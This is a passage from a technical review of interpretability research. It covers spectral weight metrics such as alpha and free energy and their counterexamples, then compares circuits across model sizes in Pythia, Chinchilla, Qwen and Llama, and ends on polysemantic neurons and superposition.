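In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) try to give these measures a statistical basis. They consider how probable the correct training answers would be if a network kept its earlier layers but had its final layer's weights drawn at random. A high probability means that the earlier layers have made the task easy. The free energy is the negative logarithm of this probability, so lower values are better.

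Calculating the free energy normally requires the training data. Wilson and colleagues assume, however, that the network reproduces its training answers exactly and that its final weights are the smallest that achieve this. Under these assumptions, the data affects the result only through terms that are the same for every model trained on the same data. After dropping these terms, the free energy per output is

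F = ½sA − ½ log G + ½ log(2π/s)

Here A is the ordinary average of the final layer's eigenvalues, and G is their geometric mean (for three eigenvalues, the cube root of their product). The setting s expresses how small the weights were expected to be. F is lowest when s = 1/A, which leaves

F = ½ log(A/G) + a constant

The ratio A/G is 1 when all the eigenvalues are equal, and it grows as they spread out. For eigenvalues of 4, 6 and 9, A is 6.33 and G is 6, so the ratio is about 1.06. For 1, 6 and 36, G is still 6 but A is 14.3, and the ratio is 2.4.

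The formula favours eigenvalues that are close together, which is in some tension with the idea that heavier tails are better. Wilson and colleagues show that, for a family of spectra resembling those of trained networks, the free energy is lowest at an intermediate heaviness. When they let every parameter of the family vary, the lowest values lie towards the spectrum of random weights. They respond that random weights do not fit the training data, so the comparison is meaningful only between networks that do. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels. Once the network had memorised the labels, its free energy closely followed the test loss, but the value did not distinguish the trained network from an untrained one.

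They tested the measure at its best setting on published models. The rank correlation between free energy and accuracy, where −1 would be a perfect ranking, was −0.71 for image classifiers, leaving out the two exceptions described below. It was −0.66 for six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models with 2 billion to 397 billion.

The results for language models are weaker than they look. A random ranking of six models would do at least as well about one time in eleven for Pythia and one time in twenty for Qwen3.5. Larger models in a family are usually better, so ranking them by size might well have predicted quality better than the free energy did. The correlation is also still unexplained, because the derivation does not cover these models. Language models seldom reproduce their training text exactly, and the version of the formula used here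 was not designed to compare final layers of different widths.

Results within a single training run were much stronger. Free energy correlated with test loss at 0.99 for Pythia-1B and 0.97 for Pythia-12B. The correlation was also strong for image classifiers, but only when Wilson and colleagues fixed s using the point in training where test loss was lowest, which requires test data. When they instead recalculated the best s at each point in training, which needs no data, the correlation for image classifiers was very poor. Both methods worked for the language models.

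The same paper compares the free energy with the older measures on several groups of image classifiers. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with accuracy, which should be negative.

| Models | Free energy | Weighted alpha | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets, older weights | −0.90 | −1.00 | −0.70 |
| ResNets, current weights | −1.00 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| DenseNets, older weights | −0.80 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
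| DenseNets, current weights | −0.80 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| All current models without dropout, except vision transformers | −0.71 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Models with dropout before the final layer | 0.00 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
| Vision transformers | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

The free energy failed on networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and on vision transformers, which process images. Weighted alpha ranked the older ResNets perfectly but could hardly rank the same architectures once their maintainers had released improved weights. This is strong evidence against weighted alpha as a general measure of quality, and it comes from a team that includes Mahoney, one of the theory's founders.

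### Changing the weights but not the function

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) make a more basic objection in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*. They argue that a measure of quality should give the same score to two networks that compute the same function, because the networks are equally good, but that most measures based on weights give them different scores.

When two layers are separated by a function that sets negative numbers to zero, multiplying all the weights in the first layer by a positive number b and dividing all those in the second by b leaves every output unchanged. The values between the layers become b times larger, but the second layer cancels the increase exactly. The eigenvalues of WᵀW, where W is the first layer's weight matrix, still grow by a factor of b². If b is 10, eigenvalues of 4, 6 and 9 become 400, 600 and 900, and their sum rises from 19 to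 1,900. The right choice of b can therefore give either the largest eigenvalue or the sum any positive value. The value and output matrices in a transformer's attention heads can be rescaled in the same way.

Alpha does not change, because it depends only on the ratios between eigenvalues. Mason-Williams and colleagues give a standard estimate of it as

α = n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min)

where n is the number of eigenvalues and λ_min is the smallest. For 4, 6 and 9 the ratios are 1, 1.5 and 2.25, their logarithms add up to 1.22, and alpha is about 2.5. For 400, 600 and 900 the ratios are the same, so alpha is still about 2.5.

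Mason-Williams and colleagues add that averaging a measure over both layers leads to the same conclusion. This is true for averages of the eigenvalues but not for averages of their logarithms, which Martin and colleagues used. If the largest eigenvalue is 9 in both layers and rescaling changes the pair to 900 and 0.09, the product is still 81, so the average logarithm stays the same. Weighted alpha does change unless the two layers have the same alpha, because it multiplies each layer's logarithm by that layer's alpha.

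### Replacing layers the network does not need

This argument does not apply to alpha, so Mason-Williams and colleagues tested alpha by experiment. They relied on an earlier finding that some layers of a trained network are robust, meaning that the network still works when their weights are replaced with untrained ones. The other layers are called critical. The untrained weights can be the layer's own starting weights (re-initialisation) or new random ones (re-randomisation).

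The first experiment used 100 small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They were right on 97 per cent of test images, and the average alpha of every layer was between 3.8 and 4.8, well inside the supposedly good range of 2 to 6. Resetting only the third, fourth or fifth layer to its starting weights lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, but often moved alpha far outside that range. Giving any layer new random weights reduced accuracy to about 10 per cent, no better than guessing, yet some of these networks had an alpha of around 5 in the replaced layer. About 17 per cent of untrained layers of this kind also had an alpha in the good range by chance.

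Larger models gave similar results. In GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights, re-randomising one of the matrices that compute queries, keys and values reduced the accuracy of next-token prediction only from 43.9 to 43.6 per cent on average. The re-randomised matrices had an average alpha of 23, and none was in the good range. In ResNet34, an image classifier, re-randomisation reduced average accuracy from 73 to 16 per cent, even though 43 per cent of one type of layer then had a good alpha. Across all the replacements in four models (these two, a vision transformer and the smaller GPT-2), the rank correlation between alpha and accuracy was between −0.13 and 0.01.

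The evidence from the largest model, Pythia-1B, is less clear because the replacements somewhat changed the function the network computed. Restoring the starting weights of a query-key-value matrix reduced accuracy from 47.7 to 42.2 per cent on average, and restoring those of the first matrix of a feed-forward block reduced it to an average of 33.3 per cent. However, alpha was outside the good range after every replacement and did not reliably distinguish harmful replacements from the others.

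Testing the claim that a network's average alpha matters takes more than replacing one layer, so Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks whose eigenvalues could not change. The networks reached similar accuracy, around 90 per cent, whether alpha was held at 2 to 6, 10 to 12 or 18 to 20. Fixing the eigenvalues lowered accuracy compared with normal training, but the value of alpha made no clear difference.

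A related experiment suggests why. A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and its spectrum contains only the amounts. Networks reached 97.5 per cent accuracy when they could learn both, 95.5 per cent when they could learn only the directions, and 37 per cent when they could learn only the amounts. Most of what these networks learned was therefore in the directions, which the spectrum omits.

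### What the counterexamples refute

The experiments show that a good alpha is neither sufficient nor necessary for a good layer. For small networks, they also make it unlikely that alpha causes good performance. These results are reasons for caution about certifying a model from its spectrum, or trying to improve one by pushing alpha into the range.

Even if someone can fake alpha by replacing a layer, it may still correlate with quality among normally trained models. No ordinary training run produces a network with one random layer in the middle, and a random layer tends to have the alpha of a random matrix. Mason-Williams and colleagues accept that well-trained networks usually have an average alpha between 2 and 6, as the five larger models in their study did before the replacements. They attribute this partly to how developers choose starting weights and partly to the training algorithm.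 In their small networks, alpha after training depended strongly on alpha before training.

If that explanation is right, the range reflects the training recipe more than quality, and the correlation should weaken when recipes differ. The results for the improved ResNet weights fit this prediction, as do those for three language models that Mason-Williams and colleagues examined. Average alpha rose from 3.9 in GPT-2 to 4.0 in GPT-2 Large and 4.8 in Pythia-1B, and accuracy rose in the same order, although the theory predicts lower alphas in better models. Three models are weak evidence, but they don't support ranking models by alpha.

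It is doubtful that the eigenvalues follow a power law. In the small networks, other long-tailed distributions fitted them significantly better, and in the large models most of the comparisons were inconclusive. Alpha may therefore be only a rough description of how heavy the tail is.

Mason-Williams and colleagues did not test the free energy, and their rescaling argument does not apply to it at its best setting. Multiplying a layer by b multiplies both A and G by b², so the ratio A/G stays the same (6.33/6 for the original eigenvalues and 633/600 after rescaling). With a fixed s, as in the training curves for image classifiers, rescaling does change the measure.

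A finer rescaling can change A/G at any setting, and alpha too, without changing the network's outputs. It multiplies each neuron's incoming weights by a different number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number, instead of multiplying a whole layer by one number. This can change the ratios between the eigenvalues. Suppose each of three neurons feeds its own output, and the final layer's eigenvalues are 4, 6 and 9. Suitable multipliers for the first and third neurons make all three eigenvalues 6. A/G then falls to 1, the best possible score, and alpha becomes infinite. Many language models allow the same change, because the last step before their output matrix multiplies each entry of the vector by its own learned number.

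The tests on published models calculated the free energy from the final layer, so changes to earlier layers cannot affect it. In the digit networks, re-randomising the first layer reduces accuracy to the level of guessing but leaves the final layer's free energy unchanged. Including earlier layers might help, but the results for these are mixed. In Pythia-12B, the free energy of most query and key matrices correlated strongly with quality, but in the wrong direction.

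The free energy is thus open to the same kind of counterexample as alpha. It may still be useful for comparing checkpoints from one training run, where the architecture and recipe stay fixed and nobody has rescaled the weights. It has a good record there, although a developer who has the checkpoints can usually measure their loss directly. It offers little protection against a supplier who wants a bad model to look good, since the supplier could rescale the weights to get any score they liked.

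Measures that combine weights with data may be more robust. In the digit networks, Mason-Williams and colleagues compared each replaced layer with the original by running test images through both and counting how often a neuron activated in one but not the other. This count had a correlation of −0.78 with accuracy, compared with about −0.05 for alpha. The method requires the original network and suitable inputs, so it cannot replace a check that uses only the weights.

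### From overall quality to one particular behaviour

A statistic that predicts quality poorly could still predict a narrower property. Preen and Smith tested this for privacy leakage, which occurs when an attacker can tell from a network's outputs whether a particular record was in its training data. They trained 44 small networks on a set of images and another 44 on a table of numerical data, varying width, depth and training settings, then attacked each network.

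Alpha had almost no correlation with the attack's overall success on the images (−0.08) but a clear one on the table (0.61). Stable rank, the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues divided by the largest, roughly measures how many directions the matrix uses. It correlated clearly with the attack's success on both the images (0.87) and the table (0.60). The usual warning sign, the gap between a network's accuracy on training data and on new data, alone explained 43 per cent of the variation in the attack's success on the images and 38 per cent on the table. Adding the logarithm of stable rank raised these figures to 82 and 62 per cent.

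This is one of the few cases in which researchers measured directly how much a weight statistic improved prediction, and the improvement was large. But larger networks naturally have a higher stable rank, and Preen and Smith suspect that stable rank mostly reflects size, which anyone can read from the architecture. They also did not check their fitted formulas on new networks. For the more realistic attacks, which must produce very few false positives, their best combination of a spectral measure and the accuracy gap explained less than 20 per cent of the variation on either dataset.

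## The same circuits compared in small and large models

Circuits, unlike statistics of the weights, describe particular behaviours, but researchers worked out the best-known circuits in small models. They found the induction circuit in a two-layer model and the circuit described next in a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. Whether these accounts help predict a larger model's behaviour depends on which parts of them still hold in that model.

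### Four simple tasks in the Pythia models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, on four tasks that even small models can learn. Pythia's developers had trained several sizes of model on the same data and saved 154 checkpoints of each over 300 billion tokens. The best-studied of the four tasks is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should give "Mary" a higher logit than "John".

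To find a circuit, the researchers estimated how much the model's output would change if a single connection between two components carried information from an altered prompt, such as one in which Mary gives the drink. They then kept the smallest set of connections with large estimated effects that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

In Pythia-160M, the IOI circuit has three steps. Some heads detect that John has appeared twice. S-inhibition heads pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from John. Name-mover heads then attend to Mary and copy the name to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the logit of the repeated name.

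To measure how much of the model's performance depended on each step, Tigges and colleagues ablated the heads named in the account and compared the damage with that from ablating every head that could have supplied the same input. Ablating the named heads generally did more than half as much damage, and for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads the figure was more than 70 per cent. This was true in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, and through the rest of training once the circuit had formed. (The 70-million-weight model never learned the task.) Name-mover heads also appeared at a similar point in training at every size, after 2 to 8 billion tokens.

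The individual heads were much less constant. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at 30 billion, but the model kept solving the task because other heads did the same job. Late in training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "11, 12" lost its role just as a head in the last layer took over. Anyone who monitored only the original heads would have wrongly concluded that the model was losing these abilities.

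The algorithm also varied in its details. Pythia-160M detects the repeated name without the duplicate-token heads that the larger models use. The copy-suppression heads hurt performance in GPT-2 by lowering the logit of the correct name, but in the Pythia models they mostly lower the logit of the wrong name, which improves performance. A researcher who relied on GPT-2 would therefore have wrongly predicted that ablating these heads improves performance in Pythia.

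This is good evidence that models of very different sizes can use the same algorithm, but the test was lenient. It checked how much a known account explained, and a score just above 50 per cent means that almost half of the effect came from other heads. The tasks were also so easy that all but the smallest model eventually performed about equally well, so there was little pressure on the larger models to develop a better method. Tigges and colleagues accept that results may differ for harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, and for other model families.

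### Larger circuits that are smaller fractions of the model

Circuits in the larger Pythia models contained more attention heads and feed-forward blocks. The correlation between model size and the number of these components was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the task.

A circuit can take up a smaller share of a larger model and still contain more connections for a person to read. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits kept 29 to 32 per cent of all connections in Pythia-70M but only 2.5 to 3.2 per cent in Pythia-1.4B. However, the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Pythia-70M has 54 heads and feed-forward blocks, and Pythia-1.4B has 408, so the larger model has nearly 60 times as many possible connections. Its circuits keep about a tenth of the share, which is still about five times as many connections.

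The larger circuits also reproduced their models less exactly. Those in Pythia-1.4B kept 83 to 94 per cent of the model's accuracy, but the gap between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's was more than twice as large as in Pythia-70M. A circuit can thus predict the top answer well and still differ considerably from the full model in the probabilities it gives other tokens.

### A circuit in a model with 70 billion weights

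The largest model in the Pythia circuit comparison is small compared with deployed systems. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, 80 layers and 64 attention heads per layer. They used multiple-choice questions to examine how the model produces the letter of the correct answer once it has identified that answer, but not how it identifies it.

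The smaller Chinchilla models cannot do the task, so this circuit could not have been found in them. When the model had to name a letter, accuracy was 26 per cent with 7 billion weights, about the same as guessing, and 68 per cent with 70 billion. The smaller model did slightly better when Lieberum and colleagues scored it on the text of the answers, which suggests that it knew some of them but could not match them to letters. They suspect that this ability appears late because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because it is hard to learn. They tested whether the methods work on a large model, not whether a small model's circuit predicts a large one's.

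The methods worked. Lieberum and colleagues calculated each component's direct contribution to the logits and found that 45 of the model's 5,200 heads and feed-forward blocks supplied 80 per cent of the total positive contribution. When they replaced the activations of all 45 with those from a question with a different correct letter, the model mostly switched to that letter. The attention patterns showed what some of the heads did. "Correct letter" heads, for example, attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it.

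In Chinchilla, the heads attend to the answer letters themselves. The induction circuit, in which a later head looks up marks that an earlier head left, would have suggested a different design. By analogy, Chinchilla might have marked the text of each answer with its letter and then looked up the text. So researchers can use the same tools on a large model without being able to guess what they will find.

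The effects of individual components were also harder to predict than the effect of the set of 45. When Lieberum and colleagues patched components one at a time, the two with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation. One head in layer 24 had a small direct contribution but a large total effect, because it supplies the correct-letter heads with information about which answer is right.

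Lieberum and colleagues then tried to find out what the correct letter heads represent. They could shrink the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance on normal questions. They guessed that these dimensions encode an item's position in a list, so that the head matches "the second item" rather than "B". If so, the heads should work equally well with other labels.

Lieberum and colleagues tested the prediction by changing the prompts. Changing the punctuation or removing the introductory sentence made little difference. With random capital letters in place of A, B, C and D, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With the labels 1 to 4, the whole model did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads therefore rely partly on position in the list and partly on the familiar letters. The researchers warn that these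 details probably matter for unusual inputs, such as a question with the labels 1, 2, C and D.

In a post also titled *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Neel Nanda, a member of the team, wrote that nothing fundamental broke at scale, although the work took many months by hand. Nanda guessed that the meaning of components is messy in models of every size, so researchers might as well study the problem in small models, where experiments are faster. The Chinchilla results are compatible with this guess but do not test it, because the study had no small model for comparison.

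### Induction heads and learning from context

Language models can pick up patterns from the text in their input without any change to their weights, which is known as in-context learning. Based on small models, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size.

They measured in-context learning by subtracting the loss on the 500th token of a text from the loss on the 50th, so a larger difference means the model benefits more from the extra context. In models with more than one layer, the difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. (A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.) Induction heads formed in the same short period. The difference then stayed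 at roughly 0.4 for the rest of training, and it was about the same in small and large models.

Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that a head's key at each position could include some of the key from the previous position. This lets a single layer form induction heads, which normally takes two layers. One-layer models, which otherwise show little in-context learning, then made the same jump in it, and models with more layers made the jump earlier in training. In small models without feed-forward blocks, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

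Olsson and colleagues said their evidence was weaker for large models, where they had no ablations and relied on correlations and examples. In a model with 13 billion weights, they found heads that copy random strings and also do something more abstract. When the model reads a sentence in English and then in French and German, one of these heads attends to the words in the earlier version that correspond to what should come next. Such examples make it plausible that induction heads do a lot in large models, but they are too few to establish how much. Olsson and colleagues also noted that mechanisms could keep changing after the jump even if the benefit stayed constant.

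### A rival mechanism that matters more in larger models

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. A function vector is a summary of a task, such as translating a word, that researchers can extract from a few attention heads. When they add it to the running sum for a prompt without useful examples, the model often still does the task.

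Every head in a model gets two scores. The induction score comes from the test on repeated random tokens. It is the share of the head's attention, during the second copy of a 50-token string, that goes to the token that followed the current token in the first copy.

For the function-vector score, the model reads ten examples of a task with their answers shuffled, followed by a new question. The experimenters replace the head's output with its average output on prompts where the answers were in the right order. The score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer:

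score = P(correct answer, with the head's output replaced) − P(correct answer, without the replacement)

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score with the top 2 per cent by function-vector score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the others. But a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than at least 90 per cent of the model's heads, and a typical induction head ranked equally high on function-vector score. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores therefore also removes some heads that carry function vectors, and the damage could come from the loss of either mechanism.

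To separate the effects of the two kinds of head, they used ablation with exclusion. When they removed induction heads, they kept any that ranked in the top 2 per cent for function vectors, and when they removed function-vector heads, they kept the top induction heads. They then measured few-shot accuracy, which is how often the model answers correctly after ten examples of a task.

In the smallest model, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally, but the difference between them widened as models grew. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. Someone who had studied only the smallest model would have wrongly predicted that removing either kind would do similar damage in the largest.

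Much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues comes from the choice of measure. When Yin and Steinhardt used the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, they found the reverse order in models with more than 345 million weights, where removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads. This makes sense, because a model can reduce its loss late in a text by repeating earlier names and phrases, without working out a task from examples. The claim about induction heads may therefore hold for what Olsson and colleagues measured, but not for the ability that most people mean by in-context learning.

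Model size still matters after allowing for this. The advantage of induction heads on the loss measure shrank as models grew, as did their effect on few-shot accuracy. In models with fewer than 160 million weights, neither kind of head had a clear effect on the loss measure. That fits poorly with the strong effects Olsson and colleagues found in their own small models, although they used different models and chose different heads to remove.

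The comparison also favours function-vector heads somewhat. They are chosen for how much they help with few-shot tasks, and the main test was few-shot accuracy. Induction heads are chosen for attending to the right place in random strings. Yin and Steinhardt calculated the function-vector scores on 26 tasks and tested the ablations on 19 others, but a head that helps with some few-shot tasks is more likely to help with others than a head chosen for something else. This bias cannot easily explain why the gap widens with model size, because they selected heads the same way in every model.

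Induction heads may also matter during training in ways that ablating them afterward cannot detect. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy started to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many of them started with high induction scores, but no function-vector head turned into an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one, and they propose testing this by removing induction heads during training.

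### Does the type of attention matter more than size?

Most of these comparisons are within one family of models, where size changes but the design stays much the same. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares two families and argues that the type of attention predicts a circuit's concentration better than the number of weights does.

The Pythia models use standard attention, in which every head has its own queries, keys and values. The Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values. In Qwen2.5-7B, each layer has 28 query heads and four sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set. Sharing them saves memory when the model is running, and Venkatesh writes that most leading deployed models use grouped-query attention or something similar.

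Venkatesh ablated attention heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to cut performance on a task by 80 per cent. The tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), repeating random tokens, and recalling facts that every model in the family knew.

| Model | IOI | Repeated tokens | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
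| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

If grouped-query attention causes this difference, that would help people analyse deployed models, because a circuit with one critical part is much easier to find and monitor than one with 93. But there are several reasons for doubt.

The counts for Qwen2.5 and Pythia use different units. Ablating a shared set of values in a Qwen2.5 model affects all six or seven query heads that use it, while ablating a head in Pythia affects only that head. In all three Qwen2.5 models, the five most important heads for IOI belong to a single group. One ablation in Qwen2.5 therefore counts as six or seven query heads, more than the two to five that Pythia needs. By the same count, the six ablations for repeated tokens in Qwen2.5-7B could cover up to 42 query heads, compared with 28 in Pythia-6.9B.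 The different units could explain every difference except the one for facts, which is too large.

The result for facts has a different problem. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical heads are in layer 0, the first layer, and the group that matters most for facts also matters most for IOI. Naming a capital city and working out who received a drink have little in common, so a group of heads essential for both may supply something that all later layers need, such as basic information about neighbouring tokens. Removing it would then damage the model generally, without showing that it contains the circuit for either task. As a control, Venkatesh ablated heads in other layers, which did no damage or even improved performance. This does not rule out general damage, because ablating the first layer is the most likely to cause it. Measuring the ablated model's loss on ordinary text would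 be a better test.

Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in their training data, tokens and training methods. The questions about facts had a different format for each family. To isolate the effect of attention, researchers would have to train models that differ only in their attention.

Finally, the paper is inconsistent in places. The text gives eight ablations for facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the table gives one. One passage attributes a 97 per cent drop in Qwen2.5-1.5B to a single shared head, while another attributes it to all of layer 0. The paper also reports that Pythia-160M has no working induction circuit, whereas Tigges and colleagues found that the same model's IOI circuit relies on induction heads. Architecture could plausibly affect how easy a model is to analyse, but these results are too weak to support a forecast about other models.

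### Training the same model again

Differences between a small and a large model mean little without a measure of how much two models of the same size differ. Researchers can get this baseline by training the same architecture twice on the same data, from different random starting weights.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared attention heads across repeated training runs of 26 configurations with up to 12 layers and 124 million weights. They trained most configurations 50 times. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of every other run, then averaged the similarities. An average of 1 means that every other run has a head with an identical attention pattern. In a model with eight layers, the average was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.7 in the fifth.

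The middle layers were generally the least stable, and this drop in stability was larger in deeper models. In the later layers, the heads without a close counterpart tended to be more important to the output than the others in their layer. The running sum was more stable than the heads that add to it, so different sets of heads can apparently produce similar totals. Weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, made the heads considerably more stable. These results cover where heads attend, not what information they move, and they come from models much smaller than those in use.

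Trott studied previous-token heads, which attend to the preceding token and form the first half of the induction circuit, in four Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights, each trained nine times. The heads appeared at nearly the same time in every run, after about 2 billion tokens. The strength of this attention followed almost the same course in runs of the same size (an average correlation of 0.99) and a very similar one across sizes (0.95). Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more strongly. The layer where the heads formed was less predictable, and in the smallest model it was layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

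*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found similar timing in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M for heads that help distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) report that the layers containing these heads also differ between runs. They therefore argue that a statement about one numbered neuron in one layer is at the wrong level of detail for a scientific theory. They add that in some settings even the overall mechanism can vary between runs, and that the models then behave differently in unusual cases. Biderman also worked on the Pythia comparison.

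If a head appears in different layers in two runs of the same model, researchers cannot expect to predict its exact layer in a large model from a small one. But the timing of previous-token heads varies so little between runs that a small model is useful for predicting it in a large one.

### Training a finished model further

Developers usually train a model further after its main training, so a circuit may also need to persist when the model's purpose changes. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which fine-tuning on new data often strengthened existing mechanisms without replacing them.

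Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied a more drastic change, in which further training turns an ordinary language model into a masked diffusion model. An ordinary model writes from left to right, while a masked diffusion model fills in missing tokens anywhere in a text over several rounds. The researchers compared two converted models, each with 7 billion weights, with their originals. For each task, they took the 1,000 connections with the largest estimated effects in each model and counted how many the converted model shared with its original.

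The Qwen2.5 model and its diffusion version shared about 320 of the 1,000 connections on IOI, but about 16 on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. On Countdown, the average depth of the important connections also fell from layer 16.5 to layer 4.8. The important connections moved towards early layers in a similar way in the other pair of models on Countdown, and in both pairs when the task was to fill a gap in the middle of a text. On IOI, where the answer depends only on what comes before it, they moved slightly later.

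Kong and colleagues conclude that further training keeps the old pathways where left-to-right processing is enough and reorganises them where it is not. Their figures support the claim about reorganisation better than the claim about keeping pathways. IOI depends only on earlier text, yet at least two-thirds of the top connections changed in both pairs. When the task was to complete a range of years, which also depends only on earlier text, the important connections moved four to six layers earlier. The top 1,000 connections are not a complete circuit, though, so this comparison could miss an algorithm that two models share.

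### What carries over to a larger model

The overall algorithm carries over from small models to large ones more consistently than other properties of circuits, but the evidence comes mostly from tasks that small models already do well. For abilities that only large models have, such as Chinchilla's ability to match multiple-choice answers to their letters, small models may have no circuit to compare.

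The location of a circuit does not carry over directly, since models of different sizes have no natural way to pair up their heads. Shao and colleagues tried to learn the pairing. They scored the importance of every head and feed-forward block in a small model and trained a matrix W to convert these scores into scores for a larger one:

ŝ = sW

The list s contains the small model's scores, and ŝ contains the scores predicted for the large model. For the Llama-3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, W converts 528 scores into 700. To train W, Shao and colleagues ran the large model on altered prompts, restored each component's normal activation to the degree set by ŝ, and adjusted W until the output matched that of the intact model.

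They then tested W on a task it had not been trained on. They measured how much performance the large model recovered when it kept only its highest-scoring components, averaged over circuits of different sizes. A random matrix scored 0.25 on each of six tasks. The predicted circuits averaged 0.44, which fell to about 0.30 when Shao and colleagues scrambled the small model's scores, so the small model did supply useful information. Circuits found directly in the large model averaged only 0.38, partly because the direct method did no better than the random matrix on subtraction, so it is a weak standard of comparison.

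The predictions were worse when the models differed more in size, and much worse for Qwen2.5 than for Llama-3. Learning W also requires many interventions on the large model. The method can make it easier to find further circuits in a large model that researchers can already experiment on, but it cannot locate a circuit in a model that has not been trained yet.

The relative importance of mechanisms is the hardest part to carry over from small models to large ones. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction scores were similar in small and large models and that function-vector scores had no clear trend with size, but the difference between the effects of removing each kind of head grew steadily as models got larger. The scores would have confirmed that a large model had both mechanisms, but only ablating the heads in the larger models showed that few-shot accuracy had come to depend mainly on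 one of them.

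## Whether neurons and features stay understandable in large models

Most of the circuits compared so far consist mainly of attention heads, but most of a transformer's weights are in its feed-forward blocks. To predict behaviour from those blocks, researchers need parts that a person can describe, and neurons are the obvious candidates. For several years most researchers thought neurons were too hard to describe, but in late 2026 several groups argued that they were easier to describe than previously thought, even in models with tens of billions of weights.

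### Why researchers turned away from neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. The best-known example, in the early image classifier InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) cites two results from 2023. In a one-layer language model at Anthropic, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Researchers at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by their most generous measure.

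The leading explanation was superposition. An activation with n entries has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√n in size, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. That is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

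h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where h is the activation, the f's are feature directions, m is much larger than n, and nearly all the a's are zero on any given input.

The scheme works only if few features are active at once. Suppose 20 features are active at strength 1 in 100 dimensions. When a later layer reads one of them, the others typically add an error of about 0.1 × √20, or 0.45. With 2,000 active features, the error would be about 4.5, too large for the layer to read any of them reliably.

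If a network packs features this way, their directions cannot all align with neurons, so each neuron responds a little to many features. To study the features, a researcher would first have to recover their directions, which is the purpose of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A related tool, the transcoder, predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input using a few active features.

But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, features can be at right angles to each other without lining up with the neurons. For example, if two neurons represent two concepts in directions at 45 degrees to the neurons, each neuron responds to both concepts, even though each concept could have had its own neuron. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the running sum, where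 the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, neurons could be readable even though the running sum is not.

### Legibility and size in image models

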